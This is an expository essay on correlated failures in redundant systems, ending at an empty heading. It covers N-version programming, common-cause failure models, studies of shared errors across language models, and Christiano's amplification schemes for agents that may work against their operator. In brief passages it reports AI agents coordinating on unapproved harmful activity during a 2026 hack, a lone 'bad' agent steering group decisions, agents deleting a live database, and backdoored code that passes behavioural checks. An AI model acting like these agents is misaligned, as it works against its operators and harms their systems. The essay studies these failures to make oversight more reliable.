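When the votes come from different models, the most important measure is the co-failure rate, the share of inputs on which every model is wrong. No rule that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those inputs, and the co-failure rate is the risk that remains if the system acts only when all models agree. Researchers often report the correlation between pairs of models instead, but with three or more models, these correlations do not determine the co-failure rate.

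A small example proves it. Three models, A, B and C, each fail half the time. In one world, the number of models that fail is always even, and in the other it is always odd. Each world has four equally likely outcomes:

| World | The four outcomes, each with probability 1/4 | All three fail | Majority fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | none fail; A and B; A and C; B and C | 0% | 75% |
| Odd | only A; only B; only C; all three | 25% | 25% |

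In both worlds, each model fails in two of the four outcomes, so its failure rate is 1/2. Any two models fail together in exactly one outcome, or 1/4 of the time, which is the same rate as for two independent models that each fail half the time. All pairwise correlations are therefore zero. Yet all three models fail together 1/4 of the time in the odd world and never in the even world. If the three models were fully independent, they would all fail together 1/8 of the time.

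Majority voting, by contrast, fails 75% of the time in the even world, where unanimity would be perfectly safe, and 25% of the time in the odd world. An operator therefore cannot determine from pairwise correlations how well either rule will work or which to prefer.

The same construction works for rare failures. If the four outcomes occur on 2% of inputs and all three models succeed on the rest, each model fails 1% of the time and each pair has a correlation of about 0.49 in both worlds. In the even world, all three models never fail together, but the majority fails on 1.5% of inputs. In the odd world, all three fail together on 0.5% of inputs, and the majority also fails on 0.5%.

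Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the general result for any pool of three or more models and describes the kind of failure that pairwise figures tend to miss. Suppose that a common-mode failure, a single cause that makes all the models fail together, occurs on a share π of inputs. On all other inputs, each model fails independently with probability α. The co-failure rate of m models is then

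π + (1 − π)αᵐ

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. If π is 0.1% and α is 0.9%, each model fails about 1% of the time and the correlation between any two is only about 0.1. By the formula above, five such models are worth 3.6 independent votes. Three independent votes would bring the failure rate of a majority down to 0.03%, but here it never falls below 0.1%, however many models vote. Standard statistical models that use only pairwise correlations predict a co-failure rate that keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows. On a mathematics test that Chen gave to 67 language models, the observed rate was about two and a half times the rate predicted this way.

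### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority output. Its supporters expected separate teams to make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large experiment designed to test whether such programs fail independently.

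Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

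Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, but they did so on 1,255. The discrepancy is proportionally far larger for bigger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected under independence. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

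Some of the students had made the same mistake. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one program tested whether three points lay on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, though an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. This oversight caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Programs could also fail together without sharing a mistake. Knight and Leveson explain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs sometimes affected the same inputs.

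Voting still helped a good deal. The average failure rate fell from about 7 in 10,000 for a single program to 4 in 100,000 for a majority of three, roughly a seventeenfold improvement. If the failures had been independent, it would have fallen to about one in a million. These are averages over all possible groups of three, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

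Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They blamed the shared failures on classroom programmers, casual development methods and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the experiments for which their critics had published failure rates. They also cited a later NASA experiment that used 20 programs and a development method close to the one the critics recommended. Its results were also inconsistent with independent failures, although majority voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

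The reply answers the charge of poor quality fairly well, but it cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere, since the 1986 experiment covered one problem and programs of about 1,000 lines at most. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for their programs, and suggested that more versions might still achieve the required reliability. The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

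### Shared difficulty as the explanation

Eckhardt and Lee's model, which they had published the year before, explains how people who never communicate can write programs that fail together. It treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might produce for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x, which measures how difficult the input is. Two programs drawn independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

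E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average over inputs. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. This is the same calculation as for repeated samples from one model, with programmers taking the place of the sampler's random numbers. The programs really are independent on any given input. But when one program fails on an unknown input, that input is probably a difficult one, and the other program becomes more likely to fail as well.

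Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with an invented example. One input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure, while four rare inputs each cause between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A random program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but in the example they do so 0.37% of the time. Once one program has failed, the chance that the other fails too is 64%.

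Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write with different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the probability that a program of each kind fails is

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance that replaces the variance can be negative. If inputs that are difficult under method A tend to be easy under method B, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this for a real project, and expected the difficulties to differ but remain positively correlated. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* that language models often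 share training data, biases and prompts, which is a reason to expect positive correlation between them too.

Even so, diversity usually helps when only one version needs to be correct, as in a reactor protection system where either of two programs can order a shutdown. If the two methods are equally reliable on average, mixing them is at least as good as using one twice. A method that is very different but much less reliable can cancel the benefit.

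Under a two-out-of-three vote, diversity can do harm even if all the methods are equally reliable. In the even world above, for example, each of the three models fails on 1% of inputs, but every input that causes a failure does so in exactly two of them, so the majority fails on 1.5%. Three identical copies of any one model would fail on only 1%. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix under such a vote that didn't depend on assumptions engineers cannot check.

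Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Airbus used separately written programs in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch such mistakes. Different teams that work from the same mistaken requirement can all implement it faithfully and agree on the wrong output. Boeing did use different types of processor in the 777's redundant computers.

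### How engineers allow for common causes

Testing two versions and finding no joint failures is weak evidence that they fail independently if the target failure rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical systems require. Engineers who assess redundant hardware usually do not assume independence. They add an explicit allowance for common-cause failures, in which one cause, such as a design mistake, a maintenance error or a fire, disables several components at once.

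The simplest allowance is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the copies. If a component fails with probability p, two copies both fail with probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1% and β at 10%, this comes to about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the 0.01% expected if failures were independent. Adding more copies reduces only the second term, so the result never falls below 0.1%. Chen's common-mode example has the same structure, with π in place of βp.

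The beta-factor model does not distinguish a cause that disables two of four pumps from one that disables all four. US nuclear regulators therefore mostly use alpha factors, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, define by counting past events. For a group of m redundant components, let nₖ be the number of recorded failure events in which exactly k of them failed. Then

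αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

This method avoids the problem with pairwise correlations because it counts triple and quadruple failures directly. For pairs of motor-driven pumps, α₂ is 1.07%, so about one failure event in a hundred disables both. If each pump fails once in a thousand attempts, both fail about 21 times in a million, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

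The allowance depends heavily on the cause of failure. For the same pumps, Ma and colleagues give an α₂ of 1.5% for design faults, 1.9% for human error and 3.5% for environmental causes such as heat, vibration or debris. An average over all causes can therefore be too optimistic for a system unusually exposed to one of them.

These figures come from decades of operating records, and even there data are becoming scarce. US nuclear plants recorded about 33 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001 and about three a year between 2017 and 2020. Complete failures, which disabled every component in a group, fell from five a year to one every two years. Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become harder to make as such events grow rarer.

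## How often do language models make the same mistake?

Engineers have decades of failure records for pumps, but no such records exist for language models, so researchers give models tests with known answers and count how often several samples, or several models, get the same question wrong. Nearly all of this work uses wrong test answers as an imperfect substitute for catastrophes. Models miss anywhere from a few percent to more than half of the questions on these tests, while a catastrophic output may occur once in a million samples. Test writers also choose hard questions, and a mistake in the answer key looks like a mistake that every model shares.

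Direct evidence on catastrophes is scarce. Some comes from the rebuilt agent incidents described earlier, in which a model usually repeated its harmful step. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites a real case, the 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

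### Repeated samples from one model

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 step-by-step solutions per question from each of several models and took each model's most common final answer. They expected correct lines of reasoning to end in the same answer more often than faulty ones. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% with a single greedy answer to 74.4% with self-consistency. The accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, rose from 60.1% to 78.0%.

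Even with voting, PaLM was wrong on about a quarter of the questions, because its most common answer to them was wrong. Voting also fails when none of the samples contain the correct answer. The smallest model, UL2-20B, scored 0% with or without voting on a task that required joining the last letters of four words.

Voting corrects fewer answers from stronger models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared one sample with a majority vote of five on 77 questions from the American law-school entrance exam. Voting changed none of the results for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-R1, and it corrected two answers for Claude Opus 4. Most of the remaining errors were identical in all five samples. For a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, voting corrected ten answers but made seven correct answers wrong. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's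 answers and made none wrong.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted errors that recur in every sample. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all mean the same thing. A wrong answer that appears in 80% of samples would meet this criterion less than 4% of the time, so the criterion mostly picks out questions that the model almost always gets wrong. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, on science and trivia questions.

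Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Increasing model size therefore mainly removed errors that voting might also have removed. Software that detects errors by looking for disagreement between samples also fails on self-consistent errors. On science questions, one such method rated a wrong answer from Llama-3.1-8B as more suspicious than a right one 88% of the time when the error was inconsistent, but only 46% of the time when it was self-consistent, slightly worse than chance.

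If samples on a fixed input are independent, wrong samples should agree only because the model favours one wrong answer to that question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, using two tests that are common in this research. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They ran each question four times, with 32 samples per run. They used three of the runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer, simulated independent samples with those frequencies, and compared the simulated samples with the fourth run.

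For five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement among wrong samples. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA-Diamond but only 59–78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 data came from many people who each wrote their own prompts, so the input varied. Differences in the preferred answer between runs are large enough to account for the remaining agreement, so there is no sign that the samples depend on each other.

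### Long documents

The layout of an input can push all the samples towards the same mistake. *Self-Consistency Falls Short!* (Byerly and Khashabi, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three Llama 3 models and three Qwen2.5 models on summarising and answering questions about documents of several thousand words. It compared the combined result of eight samples with a single greedy answer. Combining samples brought no statistically significant improvement in 53 of 56 model-test pairings, and it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on one question-answering test from 47.1 to 32.0.

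Most of these tests required free-text answers, which cannot be tallied as votes, so GPT-4o chose the best of the eight samples. Only the multiple-choice test used a true majority vote. No model improved significantly on that test either, and Llama-3.1-8B lost between four and eight points.

To find the cause, Byerly and Khashabi hid one document containing the answer to a question among 10, 20 or 30 documents and asked the models which one it was. Accuracy fell steadily as the right document was placed closer to the end. With 30 documents and the right one near the end, all eight samples were wrong in nearly 60% of cases. In one example, the model chose the first document in seven of eight samples when the answer was in the last. Combining the samples made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B 20–25% less accurate than a single greedy answer, and combining 16 samples did worse than combining 8.

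Some of this loss may come from comparing a greedy answer, which uses the most probable tokens, with eight samples drawn at a temperature of 1. But the effect of position is visible in the individual samples, before they are combined. The documents were short by today's standards, at 10,000 tokens or less, and all the models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may well have changed. Still, if an agent tends to overlook a warning in the middle of a long log file, most of its samples will overlook it.

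### How far can agreement be trusted?

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that agreement among samples only loosely predicts whether an answer is correct, so agreement among 45 of 50 samples does not necessarily make an answer 90% certain. The study used 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models. Members of a graduate course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from GPQA-Diamond and AIME. Higher agreement went with more correct answers for every model on both tests, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that agreement sorted the questions perfectly.

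Agreement between samples was the weakest predictor of correctness for GPT-4.1, the largest model. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of its GPQA-Diamond results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Its majority answer was wrong 52% of the time overall, so high agreement hardly lowered the chance of an error. When GPT-4.1 mini was prompted to reason step by step before answering, only 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. A small check on three Claude models found a similar pattern. Opus 4.7's samples agreed more often than Sonnet 4.6's, but 36% of Opus's high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's.

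The 48% comes from a test that GPT-4.1 fails about half the time, so we shouldn't expect the same rate on everyday tasks. Ding also notes that some of the questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. More generally, a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, and a system that abstains when samples disagree would then abstain less often and let more errors through.

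### Do different models make different mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair, they took the multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Ding made the same comparison between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models.

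| Models compared | Test | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 models, in pairs (Kim and colleagues) | HuggingFace leaderboard | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models, in pairs (Kim and colleagues) | Helm leaderboard | 60% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (Ding) | GPQA-Diamond | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Ding) | GPQA-Diamond | 71% | 38% |
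| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 (Ding) | GPQA-Diamond | 50% | 27% |

Each leaderboard figure is based on more than 12,000 questions, but Ding's are based on 12 to 15 shared errors per pair, so the difference for Opus could be chance. The chance rates for the leaderboards are accurate only if all wrong options are equally tempting, which they rarely are. Part of the excess over chance therefore comes from convincing wrong options and might also appear among human test-takers.

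On the HuggingFace leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they shared a developer and 7.6 points more often if they shared a base architecture. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often, by about 5 points on HuggingFace and more than 13 points on Helm. Some pairs gave nearly identical wrong answers for no obvious reason. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

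These rates cover only cases where both models are wrong. Two accurate models are both wrong less often because they make fewer errors, but when they are, they are more likely than two weak models to give the same wrong answer.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether voting helps when no program can check the answer. They drew 25 samples per question from each of five open-weight models (Gemma-3-4B, two sizes of GPT-oss and two Qwen models). The yes-or-no questions covered common sense, facts, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training. None of their five voting rules, some of which weighted votes by stated confidence, consistently beat a single sample, even when they pooled all 125 votes.

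On the expert questions, from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was only 5.7%, far below the 50% that coin flips would achieve. This is partly because the test includes only questions that earlier models failed, but it is still a clear example of inputs on which nearly every vote is wrong. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 hardly helped, changing the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

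Denisov-Blanch and colleagues then tested models on questions with no right answer. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each contained 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still chose the same letter more often than chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. This measure already allows for a general preference for, say, the letter B, so the random strings themselves must have led different models to the same letter. Shared misconceptions cannot explain this agreement, which the researchers attribute to similarities in architecture and in what the models tend to learn. Choosing a letter in response to random characters is very different from making a real decision, but the result suggests that removing common errors from the training data would not make models fully independent.

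Models can also make the same mistake when they are free to write any answer. On MATH, a test of competition problems, models that were wrong on the same question gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Aggregation still succeeds in mathematics, perhaps because the correct answer is usually the most common. Depending on the model, the most common answer was wrong on only 4% to 26% of the MATH problems. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that aggregation succeeds in mathematics because programs can filter out wrong answers, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since Wang, Wei and colleagues used no such program.

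### Questions that every model gets wrong

The co-failure rate can't be calculated from agreement between pairs, so Chen measured it directly. A router sends each question to the model most likely to get it right. Neither a router nor any vote can have an accuracy higher than one minus the co-failure rate.

The pool contained up to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open-weight models. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 questions, a co-failure rate of 5.2%. The ceiling was therefore 94.8%, about 11 points above the best single model's 83.6%, but reaching it would require a system that could tell which model to trust on each question. On an easier mix of tests, several routers that Chen built captured almost none of the possible gain.

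The correlations between pairs of models predicted a co-failure rate of only 2.1% to 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for pools of two but increasingly too low as Chen added models, which is what a common-mode failure would produce. But the evidence consists of only 17 co-failures, compared with the seven or eight predicted, and the 95% confidence interval for the co-failure rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. If about nine of the 17 questions had a faulty answer key, or a correct answer in a form that the automatic grader did not recognize, most of the excess would disappear.

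Other tests suggest that the result is not peculiar to MATH-500, although each of them has even fewer such questions.

| Test | Questions | All models wrong | Co-failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| MATH-Hard | 298 | 13 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | 0% | up to 3% |
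| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 79 | 10 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

All 67 models were also tested on MATH-Hard, 18 on the programming test, and 52 on the multiple-choice version of GPQA-Diamond. The two GPQA-Diamond rows differ mainly in format. Chen took questions from the multiple-choice version, removed the options and had five language models grade the written answers. At least one model had answered each of the 79 questions correctly as multiple choice, but every model got the same ten wrong without the options.

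Guessing explains much of the contrast. A model that picks one of four options at random is right a quarter of the time, so 52 guessing models would practically never all be wrong. A co-failure rate near zero on a multiple-choice test doesn't mean that a vote would be safe, because a few lucky guesses cannot outvote a mistake that many models share. An agent that writes its own commands is closer to the free-response case, where models can all fail without agreeing. If they are all wrong in different ways, a rule that requires several matching proposals will abstain.

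### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered once, at temperature 0 and without internet access. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 90.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, all above 85%. Cohere's Command R scored lowest with 57.7%. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, getting 19 more questions wrong than Gemini did alone.

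Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, so the researchers' conclusion that it does not help is a little too strong. The average model scored about 75%, and the vote would have been a good choice for someone who did not know which model to trust. It lost to the four best models because it gave Command R's answer the same weight as Gemini's, and because the weaker models tended to be wrong in the same way. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If the 15 models had failed independently at their actual rates, most of them would have been wrong together on fewer than 2% of the questions, but the vote failed on almost 16%.

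There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong. On the other 43 or so that the vote got wrong, at least one model answered correctly but was outvoted. One of the five concerned a specific government resolution that the prompt did not include, so all the models lacked the same information. On two others, the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models chose a concrete alternative instead. The researchers describe the fourth question as ambiguous and the fifth as a matter of contested legal doctrine, so the models may not have been wrong on those two.

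Missing information is probably the most relevant of these causes for agents. If nobody has told the agents that a storage volume holds the live database, fifteen different models may all consider it safe to delete. Choosing models from different companies would not necessarily help. When Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they gave the same answers, the groups matched ability more closely than manufacturer, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

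### What reduces shared errors?

Rewording the prompt for each sample is easy, but there is little evidence that it makes errors much less correlated. Participants in Ding's study wrote their own prompts, but on 28% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them. Byerly and Khashabi placed the question before the documents, after them, or in both places. Asking the question twice added at most 2 to 3 points, and all three versions still did badly when the right document came late. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that varied prompts do not raise the ceiling on majority voting, because the errors remain just as correlated.

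Changing the order of the options has a larger effect. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content after shuffling on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Voting across several orders could therefore expose answers that depend on position, although Ding did not measure whether it would improve accuracy.

Rewording may also matter more for catastrophes than for exam questions. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent change in wording can make a harmful answer far more likely. If only a few wordings are dangerous, a vote across many wordings should usually reject the harmful answer, but none of these studies tested this conjecture.

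The evidence for using other model families is somewhat better. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is encouraging, but Llama-3.1-70B is five times as large and could probably answer many of the questions correctly, so the figure reflects its greater ability as well as the difference in model family.

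Chen separated these two effects by choosing six models of similar accuracy. Voting among three different models gave the right answer 2.7 percentage points more often, on average, than voting among three samples from the best one. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 across different models, which makes three votes equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and 0.80 across repeated samples, which makes them equivalent to about 1.2. On MATH-500 the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance. When models were not matched for accuracy, mixing them usually reduced accuracy. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote was less accurate than the trio's best model by an average of 2 points on easy tests and 10 on a hard one.

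Lower correlation does not always mean many fewer joint failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false statement. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept one with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The study tested 15 open-weight models from five families, mainly using small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second kind of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

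The formula helps explain why. If both models accept 20% of false statements, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces joint errors to 6.8%. Using a second model from another family therefore doesn't help if that model is noticeably less accurate.

The balance is different for rare failures because the first term almost vanishes. Suppose each of two models fails once in a thousand inputs. If they were independent, they would fail together once in a million. With a correlation of 0.36 they fail together 361 times in a million, and with 0.26 about 261 times. Switching families would then remove more than a quarter of the joint failures, which is useful but far less than the thousandfold reduction that independence would give. However, these correlations come from statements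 that models often get wrong, and the correlation between truly rare failures could be much higher or lower.

Tieman and Markou tried to choose a diverse pool without relying on family names or on answers to the test itself. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and measured the similarity of the responses with a compression program. If C(x) is the compressed size of response x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of two responses joined together, the distance between them is

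[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Two responses that share phrases and structure compress well together, so their distance is small. The researchers then corrected for the distance expected from the same characters in shuffled order, which removes the effects of length and letter frequencies. They call the result inferred generative-process diversity, and it is meant to reflect how a model puts its answers together.

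They used this measure to rank all 501,942 possible groups of five models, then compared the 200 most diverse groups with random groups of equal ability. The ten tests covered mathematics, science, general reasoning and common misconceptions. Under majority voting, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the random groups, and 72.4 correct answers, compared with 71.6. Choosing models whose responses differed in meaning reduced wrong answers by less. All five members were wrong together on 0.39 fewer questions per 100.

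A reduction of one wrong answer in ten is useful for a method that needs no answer key, but an operator would need a much larger one to make a one-in-a-thousand disaster negligible. Tieman and Markou suspect that there is little diversity to choose from, because developers use similar data, architectures and training methods, and may train some models on the outputs of others. Under a stricter rule that required four of the five models to agree, the diverse groups abstained more often than the random groups and were no more accurate when they did answer.

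## Can answers be aggregated when there is no single right one?

Voting works only if good samples match, as they do on exam questions and puzzle moves. But two good essays almost never share their wording, and two sound plans for moving a database may have no command in common. *ModeX* (2026) describes a majority among unlimited possible outputs as "no longer directly countable". A majority vote on such outputs would almost never return anything, and a plurality vote can be dangerous. Suppose a model has a million equally likely good answers to a request and gives one particular catastrophic answer 1% of the time. Among 100 samples, the good answers will almost certainly all be different, but the catastrophic answer has a 26% chance of appearing at least twice and winning the vote.

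### Grouping answers that do the same thing

Programs are easier to compare than essays because a computer can run them. Many differently written programs do the same thing, so a model's probability is split among them. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) calls this problem "program aliasing". *Semantic Voting* (2026) describes a remedy that runs every candidate on the same test inputs in an isolated process and records each result, error type or timeout. Candidates with identical records form a group, and the method returns the shortest program from the largest group that ran without errors.

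Exact matching can fail even here, because two correct programs may give different outputs on one unusual input. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) instead run every program on the same test inputs, count how often its outputs match those of the other programs, and choose the program with the most matches. This program is the medoid, with distance defined by how often outputs differ. On a set of programming problems, a small Qwen model solved 30.8% with a single sample and 41.2% with the medoid of 64 samples. At least one of the 64 was correct on 48.9% of the problems, so choosing the medoid achieved more than half the gain possible from perfect selection.

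Launer and colleagues also found that the models often agreed on incorrect programs. Comparing behaviour also covers only the inputs someone thought to test, so it can miss rare catastrophes. A program with a back door that opens for one secret password will produce the same outputs as a clean program on ordinary test inputs, so the two will end up in the same group.

For text, the usual substitute for running a program is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) grouped samples by embedding and returned the one nearest the centre of the largest group. Compared with picking a sample at random, this improved accuracy by up to 17 points in mathematics and up to 4 in programming. For news summaries, the gain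 was only about one point on a score that counts words shared with a reference summary. These scores measure average quality, and a dangerous summary could have nearly the same embedding as a safe one.

### Agents that approve each other's proposals

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed having agents judge each other's answers, so the answers don't have to match. He wanted to build a strong agent from many copies of a weaker one, but any one copy can ruin the combined result. His method, reliability amplification, would make each copy less likely to produce a bad answer, but it would use more computation.

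In his scheme, three agents discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each agent then approves as many proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. Let ε be the probability that an agent is bad, meaning it works against its operator. The scheme offers no protection when two or more of the three are bad, which happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, as in a majority vote.

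Exactly one agent is bad with a probability of about 3ε. A random choice would then select its proposal a third of the time, for an overall risk of about ε, which is no better than using one agent. If the two good agents always approve each other's proposals and reject the bad one, only the risk of order ε² remains. Between these extremes, let w be the chance that a lone bad agent gets its proposal through. The overall risk is then about

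3wε + 3ε²

With ε = 1% and w = 10%, this comes to 0.33%, a threefold reduction. Good agents therefore only need to be somewhat better than chance at recognizing good proposals. Christiano hoped that repeating the procedure would turn a modest gain into a large one.

If the agents cannot recognize good proposals at all, no method of aggregation helps. Christiano's example is an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. When agents with different good answers have no way of agreeing, the bad answer looks like all the others, since 1% of agents give each one. The failure rate then cannot fall below 1%, however many agents take part. Ordinary fault-tolerant computing avoids this problem because all working copies of a circuit produce the same output.

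The agents also need roughly balanced abilities. A bad agent that cannot get its own proposal accepted can still swing the decision towards whichever of the two good agents' proposals is more likely to go wrong. Equally capable agents can compensate by preferring the better action, but a much smarter bad agent can exploit flaws that the others cannot foresee. Discussion also takes time that the agents could have spent on the decision itself.

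Tasks that require many successive decisions add another condition. Three good agents may each plan a different design for a program, and accepting one agent's first step commits the system to that agent's design. If that agent later fails, the other two don't know how to continue. Christiano concluded that the agents must be able to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue. This is a much stronger requirement than recognizing a good next step, and it applies to most of what coding agents do.

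### Making bad inputs harder to find

Christiano's calculation assumes that ε is small on every input. On inputs that make nearly every agent fail, the scheme would raise the failure rate, as voting does. He treated this as a separate problem, security amplification, and measured progress by how hard it is to find a bad input. The share of random inputs that are bad matters less when an attacker is searching for bad ones.

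His proposed method, meta-execution, keeps any single agent from seeing the whole input. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. The system could split a message into words, give each word to a different copy of the agent, and have other copies work out the meaning by asking questions about the parts. An attacker would then have to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, instead of just sending it. If the copies also behave somewhat randomly, this might happen only rarely, and reliability amplification could then reduce the remaining failures. Christiano later wrote that meta-execution cannot work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible.

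### Consensus sampling

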